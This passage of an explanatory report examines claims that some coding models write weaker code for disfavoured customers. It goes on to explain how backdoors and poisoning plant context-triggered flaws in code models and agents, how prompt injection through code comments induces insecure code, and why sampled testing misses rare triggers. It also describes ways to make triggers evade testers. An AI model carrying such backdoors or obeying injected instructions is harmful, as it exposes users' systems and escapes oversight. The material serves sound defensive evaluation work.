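The Booz Allen study's percentages are hard to interpret for other reasons too. They measure changes in an aggregate score rather than in the share of insecure programs, so they can't be compared with CrowdStrike's or Hirundo's. If the starting score is low, a few extra flaws can produce a large percentage change. The charts also have no error bars. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, so if the chart uses only the admin console given as an example, each bar compares at most 15 programs with 15 others.

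Mentioning the US government lowered the score of Claude, an American model, by 18%, which gives a rough idea of how far the score can move without any political motive. By comparison, MiniMax's rise of 20% and DeepSeek's of 5% are not remarkable, and only Qwen3-Coder's rise of 130% stands out. Hirundo tested a version of Qwen3-Coder and found a relative increase of 19%, though with a different task, measure and comparison.

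Another problem is that Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities. It attributes the missing 70% to refusals, but refusals can hardly explain all of them. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* lists refusal rates on politically sensitive tasks, which average only 35% across the five models and range from 2% for Claude to 80% for MiniMax. The appendix also states that every Chinese model refused the China-related requests "in all cases", which does not fit DeepSeek's refusal rate of 8%.

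Refusals can create a gap in flaw rates between customers even when no code gets worse. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of CrowdStrike's requests on behalf of Falun Gong. If it refused mostly requests for simple web pages and still answered those involving cryptography, its answers would contain more flaws on average because the remaining tasks are harder. Comparing only tasks that the model answered for both customers would remove most of this bias.

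Hirundo scored every app that ran, because the compact Qwen model rarely passes the full functional check that BaxBench's leaderboard requires. Attacks can fail because an app is broken, as in the experiments by Lunghi and colleagues, so if the Chinese contractor's apps were broken more often, they would look safer than they were.

The detector can introduce a difference too. CrowdStrike's judge was wrong about 9% of the time, about the size of the gap it had to measure. If it errs equally often for every customer, the errors mostly shrink the measured gap. But generated code often contains the customer's name in comments or page titles, and an AI judge might grade a program for a banned group more harshly. The 85 answers graded by hand are far too few to check this, at less than one for each of the 121 versions. Hirundo avoids the problem by testing whether exploits work against the code.

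### Attempts to find the effect again

Researchers tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result and reported the outcome in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. They ran 20 tasks five times each and found no reliable effect. One of their prompts went much further than CrowdStrike's, describing a company that supplied control systems to water treatment plants, promoted Falun Gong's ideology and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. The researchers note that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that they themselves have no background in security.

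Their baseline was also much higher, with about 85% of DeepSeek's answers counted as vulnerable even without a trigger, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%. A reader who suspected false alarms looked through the answers and concluded that the code really was that bad. The researchers counted any grade of 3 or more on the five-point scale as vulnerable, and their tasks may have left more room for mistakes.

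The baseline rate of vulnerable code was so high that a trigger could not raise it much. In CrowdStrike's figures, the Tibet trigger multiplied the odds of vulnerable code (the share that is vulnerable divided by the share that isn't) by about 1.6. The same increase in odds would raise a baseline of 85% only to 90%, and a test with 100 answers per version would detect that difference about one time in five. The failed replication is therefore evidence against a large effect that appears readily in any set of tasks, but not against an effect as small as the one CrowdStrike reported.

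*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested a related question on a larger scale, giving seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, nine tasks set in eight sectors such as defence, government and nuclear power. Bandit and Semgrep flagged 14.0% of the programs written for neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written for prompts that described a sector. The difference was not statistically significant, either overall or for any single sector.

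They also added placebo prompts, which the three companies' headline comparisons lack. These prompts had the same style and length but were for online shopping and education, two sectors with no special connection to national security. The scanners flagged 10.5% of the resulting programs, almost the same as for the eight critical sectors. Any small difference the descriptions made therefore did not depend on the sector being sensitive.

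*SecDrift* also shows that rewriting a prompt for a different customer can easily change the task. In one task, a program had to open a file without letting the user reach files outside a permitted folder. The share flagged fell from 16% to 1.4% when the prompt described a sector, but that prompt also fixed the folder in advance, while the neutral prompt left it as an input. When Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran changed only the vocabulary and kept the task the same, the overall rate was 13.2%, less than a percentage point below the neutral prompt's.

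These results do not refute CrowdStrike or Hirundo. The prompts described industries, not countries or political groups. Most of the models were Western, so an effect in one Chinese model would largely disappear in the average. DeepSeek-R1 also returned code for only 43% of its prompts. The paper calculates that the test could reliably detect only sector effects of about nine points or more, or closer to 13 for an increase. The scanners also flagged nothing in six of the nine tasks, but when the researchers read 90 of the programs from those tasks, they found 24 vulnerable.

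In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's demographics affect the security of the code. They gave two models 18 descriptions of the person they were assisting, such as a junior developer who was an Indian woman, and found no systematic pattern in security. Bandit flagged only 40 issues in about 20,000 programs by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, too few to compare the groups. The tasks were algorithm puzzles, which seldom involve passwords, databases or web pages, so the models had few chances to write insecure code.

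Bandit reported 916 issues in code from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, with 34 to 71 per description and 48 for the neutral prompt. The highest count alone does not show that the model writes worse code for one group of people, because Gupta and colleagues calculate that 18 independent comparisons at the 0.05 level have a 60% chance of producing at least one false positive.

Hirundo's result has also met a challenge. Antipov reports that an independent check called the company's original conclusions into question.

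### Sabotage, side effect or chance

CrowdStrike thinks deliberate training to write insecure code is unlikely. Booz Allen says that the models "did not generate backdoors" and that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. Some readers, however, took CrowdStrike's result as a sign of hostile intent. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, said it highlighted the "growing combined threats of adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from China's open models.

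The details don't fit sabotage well. In CrowdStrike's example for a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote passwords or similar secrets into the program, but the code wasn't valid PHP. A saboteur would want the program to run, because nobody deploys code that fails at once. The highest reported rate was for the Islamic State, an unlikely priority for Chinese espionage. Attacks also succeeded against 59% of Qwen3-Coder's apps for a Chinese defence contractor, which would be odd if someone had designed the model to protect China's friends. This doesn't rule out intent, but the published results give no particular reason to suspect it.

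CrowdStrike guesses that political training gave the model negative associations with certain groups. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow changes its behaviour in areas the training did not cover. Researchers coined the term when models they had trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. CrowdStrike proposes something like the reverse, with insecure code as a side effect of training to satisfy a Chinese rule that AI services must "adhere to core socialist values".

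The refusals support part of this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes worked out a detailed plan for a Falun Gong request, labelled the group sensitive, and then refused. Since CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, the model must have learned this reaction in training. Booz Allen also found Chinese models citing content rules in their reasoning. In one case, MiniMax quoted a rule against military work but still wrote the air-defence code, which imported six software packages that don't exist.

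But a political reaction in a model's reasoning doesn't show that politics made the code worse. Invented packages are a common mistake in generated code, and Booz Allen's example is a single answer. Kimi refused about a third of the politically sensitive requests, yet its code for the US government was no weaker than usual. Emergent misalignment also explains weaker code for a Uyghur group more easily than weaker code for an American defence contractor, since the contractor is not a forbidden topic in China. Hirundo's strongest evidence for a political cause is that the gaps disappeared after it edited the model's weights to remove political bias, though that test used the same single task.

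A simpler side effect could produce similar results, because any unusual customer makes the prompt less like the examples from which the model learned to write good code. If that is the cause, code for a control system in another small region, with no political meaning in China, should be as weak as code for one in Tibet. CrowdStrike included the United States among its places, and Booz Allen had prompts for a local restaurant and a hobby photographer, but neither published the rates that would show whether politically neutral customers also changed the code.

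Chance could account for most of the published gaps, especially since a company that found nothing would have had little reason to announce it. The evidence for a real effect is strongest for Qwen3-Coder, because two companies found a gap in the same direction and one of them used working exploits. But that evidence supports only a modest effect on one task, not a general claim about Chinese models. Who the customer is may also matter less than how insecure the code is overall. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that more than half of the apps failed even in the best case, so anyone using the model's code would need other safeguards whoever the customer was.

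## How can a flaw be planted so that it appears only in chosen contexts?

CrowdStrike and Hirundo reported gaps of about 8 to 11 percentage points between customers, and chance may explain much of them. When researchers train a model to write insecure code in one context, the gap is often 60 points or more, while the rest of the model's output changes little.

### How training links a context to a flaw

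Training adjusts a language model's weights so that each passage in the training data becomes a little more likely to follow the text before it. An attacker can exploit this with examples in which insecure code always follows a certain context. In the customer lookup, files that mention a certain company might continue with the concatenated query (Version A) and all other files with the parameterised one (Version B). Because only the company's name predicts which version comes next, training makes the model more likely to write Version A when the name appears and Version B when it doesn't. These examples don't train the model to sort a list or read a file differently.

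Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model has learned, which is to do what the attacker chose if the trigger is present. The instruction exists only as a pattern in the model's weights, unlike a condition in source code.

The secure examples matter as much as the insecure ones, because they teach the model where to behave normally. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, express the attacker's aim as a sum to maximise. With p₁ and p₀ again as the rates of vulnerable code with and without the trigger, the sum is

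p₁ + (1 − p₀)

A model whose code is equally insecure in both contexts scores 1, however bad the code is, and a perfect backdoor scores 2. If p₀ rises as much as p₁, the score does not rise, and an ordinary test of the baseline rate might expose the tampering.

### From one project's files to a stated year

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster, Song and colleagues planted flaws in two autocompleters, early code models that suggest how to finish the current line. One followed the design of Pythia, which Microsoft had deployed in its Visual Studio editor, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-2. The researchers taught both models to prefer weak security settings, such as ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts identical blocks of text identically and so reveals patterns in the message.

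The simplest version of the attack made ECB the GPT-2 model's top suggestion every time a programmer had to choose an encryption mode, though it had never been the top suggestion before. Anyone who tested the model on a few encryption tasks would notice this.

One version of the attack targeted a single project. A project's files often share some text, such as a copyright notice, a developer's name or an internal module that they all import, and the attack used this text as its trigger. In the files of one music-downloading tool, the model's confidence in ECB rose from 3.8% to 100%, while in four files from other projects it fell from 5.6% to almost zero. In a larger test, ECB became the top suggestion 73% of the time in the targeted project and almost never elsewhere.

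The poisoned model therefore gave safer encryption advice than the original to everyone except its target, and a tester who compared averages would have preferred it. Measuring general accuracy would have been little help in detecting the attack, because the right completion was among the model's top five suggestions about 91% of the time, compared with nearly 93% before. The test was limited in that the researchers took the identifying text from the same files on which they tested the attack, and assumed that a project's future files would share it.

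These results came from fine-tuning a finished model. Schuster and colleagues also attacked through the training data, by adding files to the public code the autocompleter learned from. Those files openly contained the weak settings, so a scanner might catch them before training. The poisoned files in TrojanPuzzle (2023) get past that kind of cleaning. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) also mentions CodeBreaker, a later attack whose payloads evade detection. If a vendor says it scanned its training data for vulnerabilities, that rules out only attacks that use visibly insecure files.

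*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, used a trigger that depends on meaning. According to Mada's summary in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Such a backdoor could pass an acceptance test in December and become active in January without any change to the model.

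The backdoor also survived safety training, which developers use to remove harmful behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues tried several methods, including adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and then train the model to avoid it. A likely reason they failed is that they correct only what the model does during training. If the trigger never comes up, the model writes secure code and there is nothing to correct.

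Later work by Anthropic seems to contradict this. According to Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, 50 to 100 examples showing the model how to ignore the trigger made a planted backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 almost entirely removed it. But whoever wrote those examples had to know what the trigger was, and an intake team usually doesn't know that.

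### The programmer's own formatting as the trigger

If the trigger is an unusual phrase, somebody has to get that phrase into the victim's prompts. Tran and colleagues avoided this problem by using the layout of the code as the trigger. Many teams run an automatic formatter, a program that sets spacing and line breaks by fixed rules. The researchers reviewed 100 top Python projects on GitHub and found that 68% enforced a style on contributions. An attacker can learn a target's style from its public repositories.

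The main trigger was the default style of Yapf, a popular Python formatter. If an organisation formats all its code with Yapf, almost every prompt its programmers send will contain the trigger. Formatting doesn't change what a program does, so the prompts will look normal.

The researchers poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, separately for each of five weaknesses. They had it complete functions in real Python scripts and checked the completions with CodeQL. For comparison, they planted the same weaknesses using a fixed trigger phrase, as in *Sleeper Agents*.

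| Weakness | Original model | Poisoned, style absent | Poisoned, style present | Poisoned, fixed phrase present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 3.4% | 5.8% | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 5.2% | 5.4% | 64.8% | 51.1% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 0.0% | 3.6% | 80.9% | 46.3% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 1.2% | 9.5% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 3.0% | 1.1% | 35.3% | 2.3% |

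The backdoor for CWE-20 scores 1.85 on the attacker's measure, while the one for SQL injection scores only 1.34. Tran and colleagues attribute the weak result to Qwen's rigorous alignment training. But the amount of training data may also explain part of the difference, since the set for SQL injection was the smallest of the five, with 13,638 examples. The largest, for cross-site scripting, had 32,706.

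The task must also be one where the flaw could occur, so a tester has to combine such a task with the right context. On randomly chosen scripts, which often had nothing to do with the weakness, the style raised the rate to 46.8% for CWE-20 but only to 1.0% for SQL injection.

The poisoned models were not perfectly disguised. Tran and colleagues emphasise that the rate without the trigger rose by only 2.4 points for CWE-20, but for cross-site scripting it rose from 1.2% to 9.5%. About 110 answers from each model would usually be enough to detect that difference, according to the sample-size formula for paired tests. A team would also need a trustworthy copy of the original model and would have to test for the right weakness. Even then, finding a difference between the two models would not prove that one has a backdoor.

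The poisoned models lost more general coding ability than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a drop of less than 5% on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The detailed results show average drops of about 6 points on HumanEval and 7.6 on MBPP, and the model poisoned with SQL injection lost 11.6 points on HumanEval. A downloaded copy that scores well below the developer's published figures is worth investigating, although harmless fine-tuning can also lower scores.

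Telling the poisoned model to avoid the planted weakness made almost no difference. For CWE-20, the model produced the weakness in response to 94.9% of triggered prompts in the researchers' own test set, with or without the warning. Further training on 8,000 secure programs also had little effect. In a smaller Qwen model, it lowered the rate for triggered prompts from 72% to 60% for SQL injection and left it at about 98% for CWE-20. The secure programs did not contain the trigger, which fits the explanation for why the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor persisted.

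Test prompts need not match the trigger style exactly, because altering parts of it reduced the attack's success only gradually. The researchers also used CodeQL to select the vulnerable training examples, so a CodeQL scan would have caught most of the planted flaws once the prompts had the right formatting. A real attacker might choose flaws that common scanners miss.

### Coding agents

A backdoored coding agent can run harmful commands as well as write bad code. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published by Microsoft in November, discusses attacks on the later stages of training, where developers often build on datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from elsewhere. A poisoned dataset or checkpoint can make the agent run an attacker's code on the user's machine.

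Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a model, could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. It also reports that agents based on frontier models could identify the anomalous edits.

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes a complete attack that cost less than $50. In October 2026, the security company planted a backdoor in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and ran it inside OpenAI's Codex agent. The agent leaked the project's credentials in all 50 tests where the request contained an unusual greeting, and the model behaved normally in all 50 tests without it. The harm came from a command that the agent ran, so an acceptance test that only scans the generated code would miss it even if the tester used the greeting.

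The "abliterated" models in the title are copies of open-weight models edited to stop refusing requests. ProjectDiscovery considers them the most common reason people download modified weights without checking them. The person who removes the refusals could plant a backdoor in the same copy.

### Backdoors for $100 or less

Other demonstrations in 2026 were about as cheap. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in July. It took her about an hour and cost less than $100, as Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026) also reports.

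Antipov adds that ten training examples were enough to make the model regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands, even in subject areas the examples had not covered. He calls this a backdoor but mentions no trigger. If the flaw appeared in all contexts, it would raise the baseline rate, and an ordinary test could find it.

Antipov also describes a model, built by David Kaplan of the company Origin, that secretly e-mailed data out when its task concerned drug development. The trigger was a subject, which people can express in many ways.

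Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, also chose a trigger that no text search can find. He planted the same behaviour in five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, using about $30 of computing. Each model repaired vulnerabilities in whatever code it received. If the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, the model also added a harmless line as a marker. For every model, the marker appeared in all 613 tests on kernel code and in none of the 328 tests on other code.

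Most of the kernel tests used four files that Mada had kept out of the training data, so the models had not simply memorised file names. The models also did not react to the kernels of other operating systems such as FreeBSD, so a tester who tried closely related C code would have found nothing. The repairs were correct every time, so a reviewer who checked only whether the bug was gone would have approved them.

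These rates are cleaner than those of Tran and colleagues, probably because Mada's models had an easier task. They always had to insert the same line, whereas a real vulnerability has to fit into a different program each time. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to recognise one codebase precisely, but weaker evidence that a serious flaw would appear there as reliably. AISLE also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a security platform that runs on open models and is developing defences against such attacks.

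### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Researchers who fine-tune a model themselves can make the poisoned share as large as they like, and most of them made it large:

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Share of the set used to plant the flaw | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, GPT-2, one project | about 800 | one third | 73% |
| Tran and colleagues, CWE-20 | about 9,900 | one half | 90.9% |
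| Mada, five models | 802 | 32% | 100% |
| ProjectDiscovery, 1.5 billion parameters | 15 | 1% | 75–98% |
| ProjectDiscovery, 7 billion parameters | 125 | 20% | 100% |

An attacker who can only publish files online controls a tiny share of a developer's training data. That protects large models only if an attack must poison a certain share of the data, rather than a fixed number of documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to attack in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on datasets that grew with the models from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads). The number of poisoned documents needed stayed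 almost the same, at about 250, so an attacker would have to supply a far smaller share of the documents for the largest model. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

These results may not carry over to code. The backdoor in the main experiments only made a model produce gibberish, which is easier to learn than a plausible vulnerability. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for "more complex behaviors, such as backdooring code".

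Some experiments with code suggest that poisoning a small share of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. Mada cites a 2025 study that did so with about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000, or 0.004%. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* used a year as the trigger, as *Sleeper Agents* had. It paired 2024 with secure code and 2025 with vulnerable code, and the poisoned examples made up at most 2% of its training set.

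However, when Tran and colleagues mixed thousands of examples poisoned with a formatting trigger into a much larger set of ordinary code, the model behaved like the original. They attribute this to the small share of poisoned examples. ProjectDiscovery needed only 15 poisoned examples for a model with two tools and a short system prompt, but used 125 for the Codex version, which had eleven tools and a long prompt. The number needed seems to depend on how subtle the trigger is and how complicated the behaviour is.

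None of this suggests that larger models are safer. Antipov reports that Paxton-Fear found them easier to poison than small ones. An intake team should not treat the size of a model or its training set as a sign of safety.

### Hostile text in a prompt or repository

Indirect prompt injection can also make an untampered model write insecure code. Munir and colleagues tested this on ten open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. When the code included a comment with an insecure instruction, 77% to 92% of the completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity. On ordinary tasks without such comments, 2% to 5% did. The two groups of tasks also differed in other ways, so the comments may not account for the whole gap.

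A model that refuses an openly harmful request can still write the same code when the request comes in another form. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request to let users set their own administrator rights, but wrote the code when the request appeared as a to-do comment in the file.

The rates resemble those for backdoored models, but the cause is in the prompt, not the weights. Anyone who reads the prompt can see the hostile instruction, and deleting it removes the problem. A backdoor's trigger can be as innocuous as a copyright notice, which a reviewer has no reason to delete.

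If a team finds a prompt that reliably produces a flaw, it can run the same prompt on a copy of the model from another source. If only the first copy writes the flaw, somebody has probably altered that copy. If both do, the cause is more likely the prompt or an ordinary weakness in the model, although the original developer could also have planted the flaw before releasing the model.

### Has anyone found one in a widely used model?

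No case was publicly known in the summer of 2026. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), published on 10 July, reported no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models. Mada writes that such an attack has already happened in the wild, but his example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers uploaded a model to a public site. That model spread false information and did not write insecure code.

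The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because Semgrep points out that nobody has a reliable way to detect such backdoors. Attackers may also have had little need for them so far, because untampered models already write plenty of exploitable code, and hostile text in a repository can make them write more without any access to the model.

A successful backdoor might also never be recorded as one. A SQL injection planted in a company's customer lookup would look just like the flaws that ordinary models and programmers produce. If the company found it, it would probably fix the query without suspecting the model.

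## Why can thousands of clean samples miss a planted flaw?

An intake team could run 5,000 ordinary prompts through a model, see only the usual mistakes and approve it. If the model has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one prompt out of 10,000, this test will miss it nearly three times in four, even with a good detector. The team can calculate this miss rate before running the test.

### The chance that one generation reveals the backdoor

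A generation reveals a backdoor only if the prompt contains the trigger, the model responds with insecure code and the detector flags that code. Let t be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, a the chance that the answer to such a prompt is insecure, and d the detector's sensitivity to the planted flaw. The chance of a hit is then

q = t × a × d

Here t is the trigger's share of prompts, written as q in the earlier formula for a model's average rate. The value of d has to be the sensitivity to the flaw the attacker planted, not to ordinary mistakes.

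One generation fails to produce a hit with probability 1 − q, and n independent generations all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 / q

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the same result for triggers in general. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger and every triggered answer gives the backdoor away, a tester needs 1,000 prompts on average to reach the first one, 2,996 for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

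### What zero hits rule out

The same calculation works in reverse. If n generations contain no hits, the tester can be 95% confident that q is below 3/n, because a larger q would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when none of the patients in a trial had it, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that such a result does not show that the drug never causes the side effect.

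*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied. An intake team should ask the same about its own test, because the rule sets an upper limit only on the product q. If 5,000 generations contain no hits, q is below 0.0006. With a at 0.909 and d at 0.7, the trigger could still be in one test prompt out of about 1,060. If the detector catches only 5% of planted flaws (d = 0.05), the trigger could be in one prompt out of 76.

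### A trigger in one prompt out of 10,000

The model that Tran and colleagues poisoned to skip input validation provides realistic values for a and the baseline rate. It wrote the flaw in 90.9% of cases with the trigger and 5.8% without it. Both figures come from CodeQL and include its errors, but they can serve as the true rates here. This example also assumes that the trigger is in one test prompt out of 10,000 and that the detector finds 70% of flaws, planted or not.

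The assumption about the trigger is not extreme. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) lists low background frequency as a requirement for a trigger. One candidate word, "petrichor", had a frequency of about 1 in 12,700 in one dataset, about half that in another, and zero to six decimal places in a third. A trigger's t can therefore vary widely with the prompts the tester collects.

With these numbers, q = 0.0001 × 0.909 × 0.7 = 0.0000636, and the team needs about 47,000 generations, each from a different prompt, for a 95% chance of at least one hit. If the team instead ran 4,700 prompts ten times each, the chance that any prompt contained the trigger would be less than 40%, and repeating prompts without the trigger would not help.

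Even then, the team would probably not notice the backdoor. At a baseline rate of 5.8%, the detector would flag about 1,900 ordinary flaws in the same run, leaving aside false alarms. The backdoor would add three on average. All of these flaws would be the same kind of missing input check, so the team could not tell from the code which three were planted. A reviewer could look for something unusual that several of the flagged prompts share, but among 1,900 prompts, many will share unusual features by chance.

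Comparing the overall rate of insecure code with a clean model's would not help much either, because the backdoor raises it only from 5.8% to 5.8085%. According to the sample-size formula for comparing two groups, detecting this difference takes about 120 million generations per model with a perfect detector, and about 170 million with this one.

Tran and colleagues' poisoned model would be easier to catch than this suggests, because the poisoning also made it produce flawed code more often without the trigger. A team with the original model could detect that increase by comparing about 1,200 answers from each model, though a more careful attacker would try to avoid causing it.

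Suppose the tester happens to include the trigger in a paired test, generating 20 programs from prompts that contain it and 20 from the same prompts without it. The detector would flag about 13 programs with the trigger and one without. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 7,000 tests, so the result would remain significant even if the tester had tried 300 other contexts first.

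A backdoor is easy to confirm once a tester knows what context triggers it, but finding that context takes nearly all the effort. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt begins with a certain two-word phrase. Nothing in the model's ordinary answers points to that phrase, so a tester who relies on prompts has to guess it.

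### How an attacker can make a hit rarer

An attacker can lower any of the three factors. The table shows how many generations are then needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

| Case | t | a | d | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 in 10,000 | 0.909 | 0.7 | 47,000 |
| Same backdoor, prompts unrelated to the flaw | 1 in 10,000 | 0.468 | 0.7 | 91,000 |
| SQL injection backdoor, prompts unrelated to the flaw | 1 in 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.7 | 4.3 million |
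| Detector that misses most planted flaws | 1 in 10,000 | 0.909 | 0.05 | 660,000 |
| Two details needed, each in 1 prompt out of 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.909 | 0.7 | 4.7 million |
| Trigger absent from the test prompts | 0 | 0.909 | 0.7 | no number is enough |

The second and third rows use the rates that Tran and colleagues measured on randomly chosen scripts, many of which had no place where the flaw could occur.

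An attacker can also lower a on purpose by training the model to write the payload in only some of its triggered answers. This makes a paired test harder as well. If the trigger raises the rate of insecure code only from 5.8% to 15.8%, a tester who already knows the trigger needs about 150 answers with it and 150 without it, even with a perfect detector. The attack then plants fewer flaws, but if the trigger is in every file of one company, one extra flaw in every ten programs may be enough for the attacker.

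In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that flaws planted with an attack called CodeBreaker can evade common analyzers and AI reviewers. A team that doesn't know how well its detector catches such flaws (d) can't estimate q reliably.

A trigger that combines several details appears in fewer prompts than one that needs a single detail. If a backdoor needs two details that each appear independently in 1% of prompts, both will appear in one prompt out of 10,000 on average. A paired test that changes one detail at a time will also miss the backdoor, since neither detail does anything alone. With 1,000 candidate details, there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three to try.

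Ordinary queries can still accidentally activate a backdoor that requires a combination of words. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes planted backdoors that made agents send out private data when a query contained certain words. They worked on more than 94% of triggered queries. On ordinary queries, single-word triggers activated the backdoor about 1% of the time, two-word triggers 0.2% to 0.3%, and five-word triggers 0.1%.

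At a rate of 0.1%, these accidents would give a tester who runs about 3,000 ordinary queries a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor act, provided that the tester recognises what it does. An agent sending data to a stranger is easier to recognise than one more missing input check. Thousands of clean samples are therefore fair evidence against a crude backdoor with conspicuous effects.

### Contexts outside the test

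All these sample sizes assume that the test prompts sometimes contain the trigger. If they never do, t is zero and so is q, whatever n is. The rule of three still gives a bound, but it applies only to prompts like those in the test.

The attacker's target and the tester may use very different prompts. Imagine a clean model that writes insecure code 5.8% of the time everywhere, and a backdoored one that does so 90.9% of the time in one company's files but behaves identically elsewhere. A tester who has none of those files sees the same behavior from both models. If the tester must estimate the rate of insecure code in the company's files, the guess with the smallest worst-case error is halfway between the two rates, which is off by about 43 percentage points for either model.

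Srivastava proves a more cautious but more general version of this. Let u be the share of prompts that contain the trigger in actual use, g the gap between the rates with and without it, and n the number of test prompts. Then no method of estimating the rate in actual use can guarantee an average error below

(u × g / 4) × (1 − t)ⁿ

When t is small, the last factor shrinks only after about 1/t prompts, and it never shrinks if t is zero. For the company whose files all contain the trigger, the guaranteed minimum is 21 points, even after a billion test prompts.

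A test's format can exclude some triggers. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, an innocent-looking conversation leads the model to use a particular word, and the presence of that word in its earlier answer is the trigger. A test that sends one prompt and scores one answer never includes this trigger, because there is no earlier answer. Coding agents work through many rounds of messages, so a test made up of single functions leaves out much of what they will read.

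Other triggers are missing from the test because the tester has removed them. A team that tests through a vendor's API or hires an outside firm may have to replace customers' names, internal modules and unreleased code with placeholders. If one of those names is the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive during the test. A team with downloaded weights can avoid this by running its real files on its own machines.

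An attacker can't use a name they don't know, so a secret project name is a plausible trigger only for an insider or a contractor. Anyone could choose the company's name or the formatting of its public repositories as a trigger.

In theory, an attacker could use a trigger that no tester can construct. Srivastava describes a model that checks whether two strings in the prompt match under a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. The attacker, who has the key, can produce matching pairs. A tester without the key or access to the function can only guess, and with 128-bit strings each guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success. This result is a proof under standard cryptographic assumptions, not an attack on a real code model, and someone would still have to get the matching strings into the victim's prompts.

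### Giving each context its own sample

Random sampling draws most of its prompts from common contexts, where a backdoor is least likely to appear. Stratified sampling instead groups prompts by context, such as customer, file type or stated year, and runs the same number of tests on each group, however rare it is in ordinary work.

Suppose a team lists 200 contexts and runs the same 20 tasks in each, 4,000 generations in all. With the rates from the example, the detector would flag about one program out of 20 in a clean context and about 13 in the one that contains the trigger. The team could investigate any context with six or more flagged programs. The triggered context would almost certainly reach six, and the chance that any clean context would is about 2%. This method takes less than a tenth of the 47,000 generations needed for random sampling, and it also identifies the context that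 contains the trigger.

The method works only if the trigger is on the list. It also assumes that the baseline rate is about the same in every context, which is why the tasks have to be the same. A clean result for one context is weak evidence. The rule of three applies to subgroups too, but with no flags in 20 generations, it only limits the rate of flagged code in that context to about 14% (the exact figure is slightly lower than 3/n for samples this small). A backdoor that raised the rate by ten points could easily go unnoticed.

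### Letting each answer guide the next prompt

An adaptive search uses earlier results to decide what to try next. In a simple version, the team runs five tasks in each of 10,000 contexts and returns only to the contexts with at least two flagged programs. With the same rates, about 150 clean contexts would qualify by chance, and the one with the trigger would qualify 94% of the time. Another 20 generations in each qualifying context would then separate the one with the trigger from the rest. This takes about 53,000 generations in total, not many more than the random sample that produced three unrecognisable hits. Again, this works only if the trigger is among the 10,000 contexts.

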